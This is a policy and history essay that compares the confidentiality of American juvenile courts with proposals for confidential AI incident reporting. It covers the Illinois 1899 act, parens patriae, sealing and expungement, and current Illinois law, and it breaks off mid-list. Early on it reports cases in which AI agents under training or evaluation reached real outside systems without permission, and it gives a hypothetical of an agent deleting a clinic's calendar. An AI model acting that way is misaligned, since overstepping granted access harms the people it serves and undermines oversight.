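# Juvenile court confidentiality as a precedent for confidential AI incident reports

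## What is being compared, and what a precedent could show

Under confidential AI incident reporting, a company tells an official body that one of its AI systems has gone wrong, and that body keeps some or all of the report from the public. Suppose a company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, deletes a week of appointments from a clinic's calendar, and a patient misses a treatment. The law could require a regulator to post the company's report on a public website, or to seal it so that no one else can read it. It could also require the regulator to publish the lesson, that an agent with permission to edit a calendar can delete everything in it, without naming the company or the clinic.

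A company that expects headlines and lawsuits if it reports an AI incident has a reason to fix the fault quietly. Confidentiality may lead it to report more, but would also reduce public accountability, meaning outsiders' ability to learn what an institution did, judge it and impose consequences. American juvenile courts offer some evidence about this tradeoff because they kept their hearings and records from the public for decades. However, the first juvenile court, which opened in Illinois in 1899, held public hearings. Confidentiality came later, and its purpose was to spare children stigma, not to encourage disclosure.

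### Juvenile courts and AI incidents

A juvenile court is separate from the criminal courts and hears the cases of children who are accused of offences or neglected. The Illinois Juvenile Court Act, which took effect on July 3, 1899, created the first one, according to Lupton (2020) in *Illinois Supreme Court History*. Until then, criminal courts had tried children much as they tried adults. In the early nineteenth century, according to Shepherd (1999) in *Juvenile Court at 100 Years*, a child under seven was immune from prosecution, prosecutors had to prove that a child between seven and fourteen was culpable, and anyone older was held responsible as an adult would be. Those courts imposed proportional punishment, a penalty based on the seriousness of the proven act. The new court rested on *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state may act as a parent to a child who needs one. Instead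 of a sentence, it issued a disposition, an order about what should happen to the child, such as probation at home, placement with another family or a term in a training school. Within a few decades, every state had such courts.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts seriously outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the agent empties the calendar and a receptionist restores it from a backup before any patient notices. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025. Some definitions left out near misses, and one included events where AI had done some good. Wei and Heim count both harmful events and near misses as incidents, which makes sense if the aim is to learn,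 since near misses are far more common. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm.

The part of the definition about permitted bounds has mattered more since 2026. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects cases from that year in which agents under training or evaluation reached real outside systems without permission. Many of those actions hurt nobody, so a definition that required harm would exclude them.

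Outsiders learn of AI incidents mostly from the press and from volunteers. By May 2024, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of "harms or near harms", held 657 incidents, and a similar collection, AIAAIC, held 905. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that anyone could submit to either, but that neither offered an incentive to do so. Companies know much more. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, many of them already gather "incident analogues" such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". California and the European Union now require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but much of what companies know falls outside these requirements.

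The case for confidentiality starts from that gap. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the organisation sharing an incident bears the downsides, above all bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. It therefore calls for any sharing system to include an option for anonymised reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a plan for a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes standards but does not enforce rules. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, puts more emphasis on transparency and accountability, and recommends mandatory reports to an independent body to achieve them.

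### What "confidential" can mean

Croxton and colleagues' hub would be confidential in the sense most people use the word, since contributors could reveal their identity to its staff alone and sensitive details of AI systems would stay inside the government. The plan also lets the staff pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, with a general instruction to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward. An enforcement lawyer could therefore contact a company that filed a report, even if its name never became public.

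The word "confidentiality" covers several separate protections. In the clinic case, suppose the company reports the deletion to a regulator, the regulator holds a hearing, and the patient sues. The table shows what happens when the law grants only one of these protections.

| Protection | Meaning | The clinic case with this protection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing | A hearing that excludes the public and the press | Reporters cannot watch the regulator question the engineers, but anyone may read the file the next day. |
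| Sealed record | A record that still exists, but that only people whom the law names or a judge admits may see | Reporters attend the hearing and print what they hear. The file stays shut. |
| Expunged record | A record that officials have destroyed, or that the law treats as if it never existed | Hearing and file are open for five years, and then the regulator destroys the file. The newspaper stories survive. |
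| Confidential report | A report whose recipient knows who sent it but may not make that public | The regulator may not say who sent the report. The patient's lawsuit can still reveal the company. |
| De-identified report | A report without the details that would reveal the reporter or organisation | Anyone may read an account that names no company and no clinic. A court can still order the company to produce the original. |
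| Evidentiary privilege | A rule that stops people from demanding a document or statement for a court case, or using it there | The report is on a public website under the company's name, yet the patient's lawyer has to prove the deletion from other evidence. |
| Penalty waiver | A promise not to impose a penalty, or to reduce it, for an event that someone properly reported | Everyone can read the report, and the patient can use it in court. The regulator does not fine the company. |

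Legislatures have enacted these protections separately for more than a century. Homer and Abbott (1910), in *Juvenile Court Laws in the United States*, summarise the Illinois act as it stood in 1907. Under it, nobody could use a child's disposition, or the evidence in the case, against that child in another court, except in a later juvenile case. Illinois had this evidentiary privilege without closing its hearings by statute, since it is not on Abbott's short list of states whose statutes excluded the public. Kansas and Missouri are not on that list either, but both required a report of juvenile cases to the governor that did not name any child or parent, which in AI policy would be called a de-identified report.

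Later juvenile law is just as mixed. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A. Delinquency*, federal statute protects juvenile records from disclosure during and after a case, but at least one federal appeals court lets trial judges decide case by case whether to close the hearing. The Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1651*, a 2013–14 bill, left the official court file open to anyone unless a court had sealed it, and made every other juvenile record confidential. Maine has something close to the third choice in the clinic case. The Maine Judicial Branch's *Confidentiality & Court Records* explains that a judge may let an outsider read a juvenile's file with the name removed, and that sealing is a separate matter that arises once the juvenile has completed the disposition.

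Sealing and expungement are also both limited to the state's own copies of a record. The Juvenile Law Center's *Failed Policies, Forfeited Futures* says that ideally sealed records would be "completely closed to the general public" and expunged records would be deleted, and it finds that few states come close to its standards. Even meeting those standards would not remove the copies that commercial background-check firms obtain in bulk while juvenile records are open. The CSG Justice Center's *Record Confidentiality* warns that employers and licensing bodies can still find records through these firms long after the state has restricted the originals. Copies of an AI incident report that had been on a public website for a week would be at least as hard to recover.

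The recipient of an anonymous report never learns who sent it, unlike the recipient of a confidential or de-identified one. Wei and Heim put "anonymous" and "de-identified" under one heading, but the difference affects follow-up. A recipient who knows the reporter's name can call with questions before removing it, whereas anonymity can make follow-up impossible. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim coded, 21 did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous.

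Protection for the reporter also doesn't depend on whether reporting is voluntary. European aviation law, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends as a pattern for the EU's AI rules, combines a duty to report with de-identification and non-punitive treatment.

### What kind of precedent

No one appears to have published a comparison of juvenile court records with AI incident reports. Wei and Heim listed 22 industries that might hold lessons for AI reporting, from nuclear energy to telecommunications, but the list includes no court. Work that connects AI with juvenile justice usually addresses other questions. *From Punishment to Protection* (2026) examines the risks of AI tools that help juvenile courts make decisions, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studies 1,331 incidents in which AI affected children. The closest work is by Lemieux and Abouzeid, who apply criminology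 to misbehaving AI agents. They include the view that an offender needs correction more than punishment, but they take it from Spanish penal reformers and do not draw on the juvenile court.

Whether the comparison is any good depends on what "precedent" means. To a lawyer, it means an earlier decision that a later court has to follow. Juvenile law has many such decisions. Lupton notes that when the Illinois Supreme Court discussed the Juvenile Court Act in 1953, it relied on its own 1913 decision in *Lindsay v. Lindsay*, which had upheld the act. But those cases concern the state's power over children, so they don't bind anyone deciding what to do with a report from an AI company.

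A precedent can also be an institutional model for others to copy, and the juvenile court was widely copied. In Homer and Abbott's summary, the 1907 law for Mobile County, Alabama, follows Colorado's law in one section and Ohio's in another, and Lupton traces today's drug treatment courts and veterans courts back to the Illinois experiment. Anyone who wanted to copy the juvenile court for AI would first have to say which of the seven protections to adopt, and which decade's version. Croxton and colleagues had easier models available in aviation, cybersecurity and drug regulation, which already had systems for collecting reports.

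The remaining option is to study the juvenile court for its consequences, whether or not anyone copies it. This is the most promising use of the history, and it depends on getting the facts right. Shepherd credits the 1899 act with having "established confidentiality for juvenile records", and Lupton, writing for the Illinois courts, describes the proceedings as confidential. The News Media & The Law's *Juvenile Justice and Openness* (2009), which draws on the historian David Tanenhaus, reports instead that reformers asked for secrecy and the legislature refused. The section of the act that dates from 1899 does call for a separate courtroom and a separate record in the state's largest county, but keeping a separate record does not by itself make it secret.

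American courts decide whether the public has a constitutional right to attend a type of proceeding partly by asking whether such proceedings have traditionally been open. The News Media & The Law describes judges who turned reporters away because they mistakenly believed that juvenile courts had always been closed to the public.

Even an accurate history of juvenile courts can answer only part of the question about AI, because those courts did not depend on anyone volunteering what they had done. Under the Illinois act, any resident of the county could file a petition about a child. Utah's law allowed the court to compel a child to testify about the alleged delinquency. Abbott mentions that states kept trials informal so that judge and child could form a friendly relationship. This may well have helped children to talk, but a trial can be informal with the public present. With an AI incident,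 the company may be the only party that knows anything happened. It also controls, as Lemieux and Abouzeid put it, "the record, the labels, and the timing". The juvenile courts can show what closed hearings did for the children and what they hid from the public. Aviation and medicine are the places to look for evidence of whether a promise of secrecy brings in reports that would otherwise never be made, because people in those fields who know about a mistake can often choose to keep quiet.

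## How the Illinois court replaced proportional punishment with treatment

In 1845 Illinois raised the age of criminal responsibility from the common law's seven to ten, and its criminal code of 1874 kept it there. Until 1899, a child of ten or more accused of a crime went before the ordinary criminal courts. Judge Merritt Pinckney, who took over Chicago's juvenile court in 1908, described the old procedure in testimony in Breckinridge and Abbott's *The Delinquent Child and the Home*, using the example of a twelve-year-old who had stolen something worth $15. The police held the child in jail with adult prisoners unless someone posted bail. A grand jury issued an indictment, the child pleaded to it without understanding it, and twelve jurors decided whether the theft had happened. If they convicted, the judge imposed the statutory penalty. Until 1891 a boy served it in the state penitentiary,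 and after that in a reformatory at Pontiac.

A criminal trial gave the child a jury, sworn testimony and the chance to confront witnesses. Breckinridge and Jeter (1920) list these safeguards in *A Summary of Juvenile-Court Legislation in the United States*, but object that a criminal court could only punish a guilty child or send an acquitted child home without help, "however great his need".

### A case under the 1899 act

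The court heard its first case on July 3, 1899, two days before it officially opened. According to Every Goddamn Day (2025), a Chicago columnist's blog, Frank and Lena Campbell accused their eleven-year-old son Henry of stealing, and Judge Richard Tuthill heard the case in front of a crowd of reformers. The act took effect on July 1, not July 3 as Lupton states.

Any reputable resident of the county could begin a case by filing a petition, and the Wisconsin Legislature soon adopted the same rule in nearly the same words. The drafters replaced the indictment with a petition and the warrant with a summons to remove every trace of criminal procedure, according to a 1907 book on the law's origins summarised by NCJRS, a federal library of criminal justice research.

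The act covered children under sixteen. It brought homeless, destitute and abandoned children into the same court as young thieves, along with any child whose home was unfit because of a parent's neglect, cruelty or depravity. "Delinquent" had a fairly narrow meaning at first. Grace Abbott's *Abstract of Juvenile Court Laws* reports that the earlier state laws applied it to children who had broken a law or a local ordinance, or who were incorrigible. By 1907 the Illinois definition also included children who wandered the streets at night, hung around railroad yards, used indecent language in public or were "growing up in idleness or crime". Abbott thought this was an improvement, because no "technical lack of jurisdiction" could then keep the court from dealing with a child who needed it.

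After receiving the petition, the court summoned whoever had custody of the child, giving at least 24 hours' notice of the hearing. This notice mattered to parents. In *People ex rel. McEntee v. Lynch*, a mother argued that because nobody had notified her, her daughter's commitment to the House of Correction was void.

The act gave a probation officer four jobs: to investigate the child's life, to represent the child's interests in court, to give the judge whatever information he wanted, and to take charge of the child before and after the hearing. A criminal court would have divided these jobs among a detective, a defence lawyer, a witness and a jailer. By 1911 most cases ended with the officer's inquiry. Pinckney estimated that no more than a quarter of complaints led to a child's appearance in court.

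The judge heard the case "in a summary manner", meaning quickly and without the formalities of a trial. Any interested party could demand a jury of six, and the judge could also call one himself. Abbott explains that legislatures included the small jury mainly out of caution. They also had the parents in mind, since a father was entitled to his child's wages and the court's order could deprive him of that income.

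A jury did not necessarily give a child much protection. In March 1900, two days after a petition reached the court, jurors found an eight-year-old Chicago girl dependent, and the judge placed her in an orphan asylum until further order. Fourteen months later the asylum asked for sole custody, and the judge granted it based on the original verdict. When the girl sought review, the appeal court dismissed her case because it had no valid defendant. The woman who had filed the petition could not be one, since she was only an instrument of the juvenile court.

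Pinckney usually put off choosing between probation, another family and an institution. He postponed the case and sent the child home with a lecture and a warning. He very rarely dismissed a case, because he thought a probation officer's visits could do some good for almost every child he saw. From 1907, once a child had come before it, the court could keep custody and guardianship until the child turned 21.

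Pinckney offered some evidence that this worked. One volunteer officer had handled about 113 children in a year, most of whom he placed on farms, and some 75 percent of them had "made good in every particular". But the figure was based on the officer's own reports, and Pinckney had no similar group of children for comparison.

### From the act to the child

Julian Mack, a former judge of the Chicago court, gave the best-known defence of the new system in *The Juvenile Court* (1909). He wrote that a criminal court asked only one question about a boy, "Has he committed this crime?" If he had, the court punished him according to the gravity of that single act, whatever he or the state needed. The juvenile judge was to ask instead what the boy was, how he had become that way, and what would keep him from getting worse.

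The shift to treatment changed what counted as evidence. Mack wanted a report on the child's family and surroundings, and a physical and mental examination before every hearing. He believed that in hundreds of cases, discovering bad eyesight or poor hearing, or performing a small operation, would completely change a boy's character, though he cited no study of such cases. The shift also changed the courtroom, where Mack thought the judge should sit at a desk with the boy beside him, near enough to put an arm around his shoulder.

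Mack distinguished the Illinois approach from the partial reform in New York and Britain, where a child still faced a specific charge. The court there had to release a child it found not guilty, however much he needed care, and it dealt with a guilty child as a criminal. Mack thought it perverse to stigmatise children first and reform them afterwards. The same concern about stigma later led courts to close their hearings and files.

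Mack saw a danger in the public, and even probation officers, regarding the juvenile judge as someone with "almost autocratic power". His remedy was to choose the right person, a trained lawyer who loved children and would serve for at least a year. Although this might produce a good judge, it gave children little protection if the judge was bad.

### *Parens patriae* and *Commonwealth v. Fisher*

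The legal basis for this was *parens patriae*, Latin for roughly "parent of the country". English courts of chancery had used the doctrine for over two centuries to protect children, though in practice mostly those with money. Mack quotes the judge Lord Eldon, who explained in 1827 that the court had the power to help any child but could not pay for "the maintenance of all the children in the kingdom". American states removed that obstacle by funding schools and institutions, which extended the court's power to poor children.

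Pennsylvania had used the doctrine in this way long before juvenile courts existed. A justice of the peace sent a girl named Mary Ann Crouse to Philadelphia's House of Refuge without a jury trial, and in 1838 the state's Supreme Court refused to release her. It held that the House's purpose was reformation and that the state, as common guardian of the community, could supersede parents who were "unequal to the task of education". The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *People ex rel. O'Connell v. Turner* (1870). It released a boy from a reformatory because it considered the reformatory a prison, where the state could send him only after a criminal trial. By the time of the 1899 act, courts had largely abandoned *Turner*. In a letter to an Iowa campaigner, Tuthill (1903) called the new law an application of "common sense rules", since all children need parental care.

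*Commonwealth v. Fisher* is the leading case on whether treatment requires the safeguards of a criminal trial. According to the Pennsylvania Superior Court (1905), Frank Fisher, a boy under sixteen, faced three indictments for larceny. The district attorney decided that a jury trial would serve neither the boy nor the public, so a judge heard the case under the state's 1903 juvenile act and committed Fisher to the House of Refuge. The district attorney then took verdicts of not guilty on all three indictments so that no criminal charge would stay open against Fisher, but he remained confined.

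In *Commonwealth v. Fisher*, Brown (1905) upheld the commitment for Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. He reasoned that the constitution guaranteed due process and a jury to people charged with crimes, but the 1903 act existed for "the salvation of children" and not for their punishment. Because a father needs no legal process to keep his son indoors, Brown argued, the state needed none when it took the father's place, and it did not matter how the child had reached the courtroom. In his view, Fisher had no right to a jury because he was not on trial. Jurors had no more say in whether a child deserved saving than in whether his father ought to save him.

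Fisher's lawyers had also objected that the act created different punishments for the same offence according to age. Brown replied that it treated everyone under sixteen alike, and that the law already put minors in a class of their own, for example when it barred young boys from coal mines. His reply explains why a court may treat a child differently from an adult, but not why two children who have done the same thing should receive different orders. He did not need to explain that, because he did not consider either order a punishment.

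The lower court had also ruled against Fisher, with two judges dissenting, but more cautiously, partly because he could have had a jury trial by asking for one. Under Brown's reasoning, a jury had nothing to decide unless the state chose to prosecute.

The argument therefore depends on whether the state's treatment really differs from punishment, and the courts mostly decided this by looking at the law's stated purpose. This could produce odd results, as in a Michigan case that Mack describes. Detroit's juvenile court act provided for six jurors and let the judge fine a delinquent child up to $25. The Michigan Supreme Court struck the act down because it held that a fine could only be a punishment, which entitled the child to twelve jurors. Yet Pennsylvania could confine a boy in the House of Refuge without a jury.

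Mack conceded that there was "a real truth" in *Turner*. He said that a state that took a child from home had to provide a proper school, "not a prison in disguise", and complained that public authorities nowhere fully recognized this duty. Brown's premise was false wherever the school was such a prison, but his conclusion remained the law. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on it again in 1954, when it held that the constitutional protection against self-incrimination did not apply in juvenile court. The US Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *In re Gault* in 1967.

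### What proportionality had limited

Proportional punishment had also protected the accused, although reformers saw it as the harsh part of the old system. The state had to name a specific act and prove it before setting a penalty, and the gravity of the act limited that penalty. Treatment has no such limit, because it is meant to continue until it has worked, however minor the act.

Suppose that in 1908 two thirteen-year-olds, Walter and Joseph, steal $15 worth of brass fittings from a Chicago railroad yard, and that the criminal code allows at most a year's confinement for a theft of that size. A criminal court can confine either boy only if the prosecutor proves the theft against him.

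In the juvenile court, the probation officer reports that Walter's father has a steady job and that his teacher speaks well of him. The judge lectures Walter and continues the case. Joseph has missed forty days of school, and his mother is a widow who speaks little English and cleans offices at night. The judge commits him to a training school. Neither order has an end date, and the court's power over both boys can last until they are 21, which is eight years away. If Walter starts to skip school in the spring, the judge can send him to the training school too, even if he has stolen nothing more. The court can also take in a third boy who stole nothing but habitually wanders about the yard, because he meets the 1907 definition of a delinquent.

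Mack would have defended the difference because a fixed sentence would return Joseph to an apartment where he spends his nights alone, perhaps after a few months among older thieves. If the training school teaches him a trade, he may be better off than under the old law. But he loses his liberty for longer than Walter because of his mother's working hours and an officer's opinion of them. He also cannot show that his confinement is excessive, because its length is no longer measured against the theft.

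Proportional punishment had also made the courts easier for outsiders to check. Anyone who knew the charges and the sentences could see whether a judge had punished two thieves unequally. To judge whether Walter and Joseph each got what they needed, an outsider would have to read the probation officer's reports on both families. Closed files therefore hide more in a system of treatment than in one of fixed penalties. Similarly, if a regulator responded to an AI incident according to the company's safety practices rather than the harm done, the public could not assess its decisions without seeing much of what it knew.

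Some judges looked to parents' rights for a limit instead. Utah's Supreme Court held in 1907 that a court could send a child to an institution only if it found that the child was delinquent and that the parents were unable or unfit to deal with it. In 1905 the Illinois Supreme Court doubted that the state could take a boy from a father who had given him a good home. Mack regarded the Illinois opinion as withdrawn, because the court agreed to rehear the case and the parties then dropped it. A limit based on parents' rights would have helped Walter more than Joseph.

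### Transfer to criminal court

An Illinois judge who thought a child unsuitable for treatment could dismiss the juvenile proceedings and hold the child for the criminal court. Pinckney did this on "very rare and special occasions", usually with a boy who had offended repeatedly and whom he considered too depraved to live with the other children in an institution. Abbott called the provision a "loophole" and found it in the laws of Massachusetts, Ohio, Oregon and Texas as well. Pennsylvania's 1903 act preserved the power to try a child on an indictment.

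Where a statute was vague, a child's case might never leave the criminal courts. Mack notes that New Hampshire's Supreme Court upheld a child's criminal conviction because the law had not expressly ruled it out, while Louisiana's required the criminal court to drop such a case and pass it to the juvenile court.

Transfer to criminal court exposed a child to prison and a criminal record, but it also restored the jury, sworn evidence and a limit on the sentence. The children judges considered worst therefore got the most legal protection. Transfer also removed some of the children least likely to reform from the juvenile court's results, but so few were transferred in Pinckney's day that this can't have changed the totals much.

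A 1982 change to Illinois law took the choice away from the judge in some cases. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, anyone aged fifteen or older whom prosecutors charged with murder, armed robbery or sexual assault had to go to adult court. For those teenagers, the state's response again depended on the seriousness of the alleged offence.

### Platt and his critics

In *The Child Savers* (1969), Anthony Platt argued that the juvenile court was not the humane break with the past that its founders described. According to Clapp's summary in *The Origins and Development of Juvenile Courts in the United States* (1990), Platt believed that the reformers wanted to strengthen parental authority and the existing economic order, and that they built a court that could label more young people as deviant and send them to reformatories. Open Oregon's *History of the Juvenile Justice System* notes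 that historians still disagree about whether the women reformers were trying to solve the problems of city life or to protect a middle-class White way of life from immigrants.

Some of the evidence for Platt's argument comes from the court's supporters. Mack wrote that most of the children came from poor families and that many had foreign parents, who often spoke no English. Girls had separate grounds for complaint, since Lupton reports that the court dealt with them overwhelmingly for breaches of "morality".

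Clapp disputes much of Platt's account. Platt treated reformatories as central to the system and hardly mentioned probation, although the reformers cared most about probation. Many of the offences he thought the 1899 act had invented were already in wide use. He presented Louise deKoven Bowen and Jane Addams as typical campaigners, but Bowen joined the work only after the court existed, and Addams was on the margins of the campaign. Clapp thinks the Chicago women campaigned because they saw themselves as mothers and wanted to keep children out of the city's jails.

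Other historians divide along similar lines. Joseph Hawes saw the courts as a humanitarian response to industrial cities and mass immigration. David Rothman thought the founders were sincere but so confident in the state that they saw no conflict between kindness and coercion. He blamed the failures on people who later used the courts for their own ends. John Sutton tested part of the question with statistics on when each state passed its law. He found no support for the idea that a felt need to control immigrants had sped up adoption, which is good evidence against one account of the reformers' motives but not evidence about whom the courts went on to supervise.

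The emphasis on probation is a weaker reply to Platt's argument about control than Clapp suggests. Steven Schlossman, who studied the Milwaukee court, found that reformers also valued probation as a way to make inept parents change their habits. Mack quotes New York's Probation Commission praising officers who found jobs for children, settled family difficulties and encouraged their charges to open bank accounts and keep better hours. A family might have been grateful for this help, but it was a lot of supervision for a case involving $15 worth of brass.

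## How juvenile hearings and records were closed, and what that achieved

The historian David Tanenhaus traces the Illinois legislature's refusal to close the new juvenile court to how Americans had treated poor children for decades. Unwanted or delinquent children had routinely ended up in asylums or on "orphan trains" that took them west for adoption. While the General Assembly was working on the bill, a local newspaper ran a front-page story that began "Child Slaves". Tanenhaus told The News Media & The Law that people feared a closed court would let the government and private organisations sell children or place them in institutions run by another religion. Jacobs, in *Juvenile Criminal Record Confidentiality*, quotes opponents who warned that "secret courts might operate to enslave poor children".

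The act gave this fear some basis, because it allowed a judge to give a child to a private society. That happened to the eight-year-old Chicago girl whose orphan asylum later obtained sole custody of her. In an open courtroom, neighbours and reporters could at least watch the judge make such an order.

### The text of the 1899 act

The act required a separate courtroom and a separate record for juvenile cases in Cook County, which includes Chicago, but no clause kept the public out of that room or limited who could read the record. These requirements probably led people to believe that the first juvenile court was confidential. *The Chicago Juvenile Court* (Jeter, 1922), a study for the federal Children's Bureau, lists separate hearings, detention apart from adults, and probation as the law's essential features, but not secrecy.

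Lupton and Shepherd are therefore wrong if they mean that the act itself made proceedings or records confidential. The separate room was meant to keep children away from adult criminals. Early laws in California, Oregon and Washington made this explicit by barring anyone else on trial or awaiting trial from a children's session, but they did not bar the public.

### Two decades of public hearings

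Reporters attended the Chicago court for years. Some printed children's names, while others chose to leave them out. Tanenhaus describes "very savvy judges" who used the press to explain the new courts' purpose and why people should support them. Judges elsewhere did the same.

Publicity could also hurt the court. In 1911 a newly elected county administration tried to put political pressure on the probation staff. Newspapers publicised cases that had supposedly ended in disaster and portrayed probation officers as "child snatchers". The county's civil service commission held three months of hearings and dismissed the chief probation officer in January 1912. Soon afterwards, a committee of five citizens reported finding no grounds for the dismissal, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the county board had no right to choose the court's officers. Jeter, who had the court's cooperation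 for her study, treats the campaign as an abuse. Even on her account, the campaign led to an outside inquiry into the probation department, the detention home and the schools where the court sent children.

Jeter's team observed the court between January 1920 and June 1921, when its hearings were still public except in the cases of delinquent girls. The courtroom's layout still gave children some privacy. Spectators sat on benches at the back, across a wide empty space from the judge, who spoke with the child over a desk. They could see which children were in court but heard little, so it was harder to find out why the children were there.

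Other rules worked against privacy. If the court could not find a parent, it had to publish a notice of the case in a newspaper. It often chose the *Calumet*, which had a circulation of 5,000. Cases of dependent children also needed a jury of six. The jurors nearly always approved what the judge had already decided, but Jeter thought their presence had great social value because six members of the public spent two weeks at a time learning about the problems of the city's children and the court's policies.

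A delinquent girl had her real hearing in a small private office, before a woman who assisted the judge. Usually the only other people there were the girl's parents, the probation officer, a female stenographer and sometimes the police officer who had filed the petition. The assistant then sent the girl to the judge with a recommendation, which he generally accepted without asking her anything in open court. Parents who objected could insist that the judge hear all the facts, but he would hear them in public. Parents rarely insisted. Jeter attributes this to the fairness of the private hearings, but the fear of having their daughter's sexual history discussed in open court must also have discouraged them.

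### How the courts closed

Other states began excluding the public long before Chicago did. According to Homer and Abbott, six states had statutes doing so at the end of 1909. Five were Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Hampshire, and New Hampshire also prohibited newspapers from publishing the proceedings. The sixth is abbreviated as Louisiana, but the 1904 law cited appears to be Iowa's. This would fit with a modern introduction to the Iowa General Assembly's *An Act Enlarging the Powers of the District Court*, which mentions the privacy that children could expect under the act. Abbott adds that judges "in a good many places" turned away spectators who had no interest in the case, although no statute required it.

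Over the next two decades, the law came to match what these judges were doing. Tanenhaus believes that as juvenile courts spread, the public came to accept that a judge's relationship with a child should be private, like a doctor's with a patient. By the late 1920s, according to Jacobs, most states had laws limiting the disclosure of children's arrests and court findings. These laws still let the police, adult courts and other government agencies see the information.

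Illinois took longer to close its hearings. Jeter's observations show that most of Chicago's hearings were still open in 1921. The Juvenile Court Act of 1965 excluded the general public but made an exception for the news media that remains in Illinois law. A judge may now forbid reporters and others in the room to reveal who the child is. The state adopted its strictest rules on records more recently, over a century after it created the juvenile court. Starting in 2014, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 098-0061* extended the limits on access to police records to cover children arrested before turning 18, rather than 17. Another act, in force since January 2018, sealed juvenile records by default.

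### The parts of the system

According to the criminologist Franklin Zimring, whom Jacobs cites, the founders of the juvenile court mainly wanted to spare young people the stigma of a criminal record and to reform those who had gone astray. Closed hearings served the first aim by limiting knowledge of an offence to a few court staff. The lack of a jury also served this aim, because there were no jurors who could talk about the case afterwards.

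The courts also dropped the vocabulary of criminal law. A child was a "respondent" who went through an "adjudication", and the court found the child "delinquent" instead of guilty. "Detention" replaced jail and "training school" replaced prison. The Chicago court never "acquitted" a child, since an acquittal implied that someone had accused the child of a specific offence. It "dismissed" the case instead. Many courts made no transcript, and on appeal the published opinion gave only initials, as in "In re J.B."

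Judges could also protect children by delaying a finding. A Chicago judge could continue a case for months while a probation officer watched the child, then dismiss it if all went well. Jeter's team read 86 files on delinquent and dependent children whose cases came up in early January 1920. The court had continued 66 of them at least once, and 20 of those continuances lasted between four and ten months. Some were for technical reasons or because nobody had turned up, but Jeter lists the stigma of a court record among the things a child could escape this way.

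Juvenile courts tried to protect the child's reputation, but they also collected far more information than a criminal court would have wanted. Mack had argued that treatment must fit the whole child, so judges asked for everything that might explain the child's behaviour. Court staff put it in what they called the "social file". According to Jacobs, this covered the child's conduct at school and at home, contacts with welfare agencies, use of alcohol and drugs, sexual activity, and how sorry the probation officer thought the child was. The file sometimes included a psychological report, but much of it was rumour and hearsay.

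The social file made secrecy more important. An employer who saw a leaked criminal conviction would learn that someone stole $15 worth of brass, but a leaked social file might include claims that his mother drank and that a neighbour suspected him of worse things, which nobody would have tested at a trial. An outsider would need the social file to check a judge's decision, yet its release could do the child the most harm.

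Legislatures listed who could read juvenile files and gave judges discretion to allow others. Some states automatically sealed a file when its subject turned 21. Some let people whose records had been sealed or expunged answer "no" when asked about a juvenile offence. Jacobs points out that this could be confusing if, for instance, a law school asked applicants to disclose even expunged records.

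Nobody knows how well these protections worked in the early decades. Jacobs doubts that courts paid much attention to information security, and thinks an insider might well have shared information with a curious friend or an employer. In a small town, people would have heard about the case anyway. The police were an even larger gap, because they kept their own records and had no particular commitment to the reformers' ideals. But reformers did persuade nearly every state to restrict the fingerprinting of children. This mattered because the police do not create a rap sheet, the running list of a person's arrests and convictions, without fingerprints.

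### Illinois law today

Illinois's Juvenile Court Act covers police records in section 1-7, court records in section 1-8 and expungement in section 5-915. Section 1-8, the Illinois General Assembly's *Confidentiality and accessibility of juvenile court records*, seals every juvenile court record that the state has not expunged. It allows disclosure for good cause if the juvenile court orders it, and limits inspection to a list of readers. The table gives the main readers on that list and two groups that have access under other parts of the section.

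| Reader | What the reader may see, and when |
|---|---|
| The child, the child's parents or guardian, and their lawyer | The whole file, at any time |
| Police | What they need for a warrant or a continuing investigation, or the file of a child whose earlier offence was gang-related |
| Judges, prosecutors, public defenders and probation officers | What they need for the juvenile case, or for a later criminal case against the same person |
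| Authorised military personnel, and federal employees whom the law authorises | The record, with no further limit in the section |
| Victims | The child's name and address, and what the court ordered |
| Researchers | Records that the presiding judge and the head of the agency agree to release, if the research reveals no child's identity |
| Police forces, prisons and fire departments that are hiring | Whether an applicant was ever found delinquent, and the records of the case |
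| A school's principal and one designated counsellor | The court's order, after a finding of a serious offence or certain weapons offences |

Private employers, landlords and newspapers are not on the list. When someone asks to inspect a file, the court must give the child's interest in confidentiality and rehabilitation more weight than the requester's interest in the information. A person who wilfully breaks the rules commits a misdemeanour, faces a $1,000 fine for each violation, and on conviction owes damages of at least $1,000. The penalties do not apply to the subject of the record, who can talk about it freely. The state is still expanding how agencies share this information. Since June 1, 2026, court clerks have had to give the state police the outcome of certain cases on request.

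A victim in Illinois can find out who the child is and what the court did, but not what the probation officer learned about how the offence happened. Someone harmed by an AI system would probably want the reverse, since the cause of the failure may matter more to them than the developer's name, which they often already know.

Illinois's *Public Act 100-0285*, which took effect in 2018, introduced sealing by default. Before that, the state treated serious cases differently from ordinary ones. For example, if a court found that a child of at least 13 had committed certain gun, gang or drug felonies, the public was entitled to the child's name, address and offence. The current section of the law contains neither that right nor an older provision that let a judge open a file to a news organisation.

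The 2018 act also changed expungement from something that people mostly had to request into something that officials mostly had to do. It defined expungement as physically destroying the record and removing the child's name from every official index and database, though prosecutors could keep their internal files. The new timetable depended on how the case had ended:

- For an arrest that led to no charges, the police had to expunge their records after a year, provided that six months had passed without another arrest or charge.
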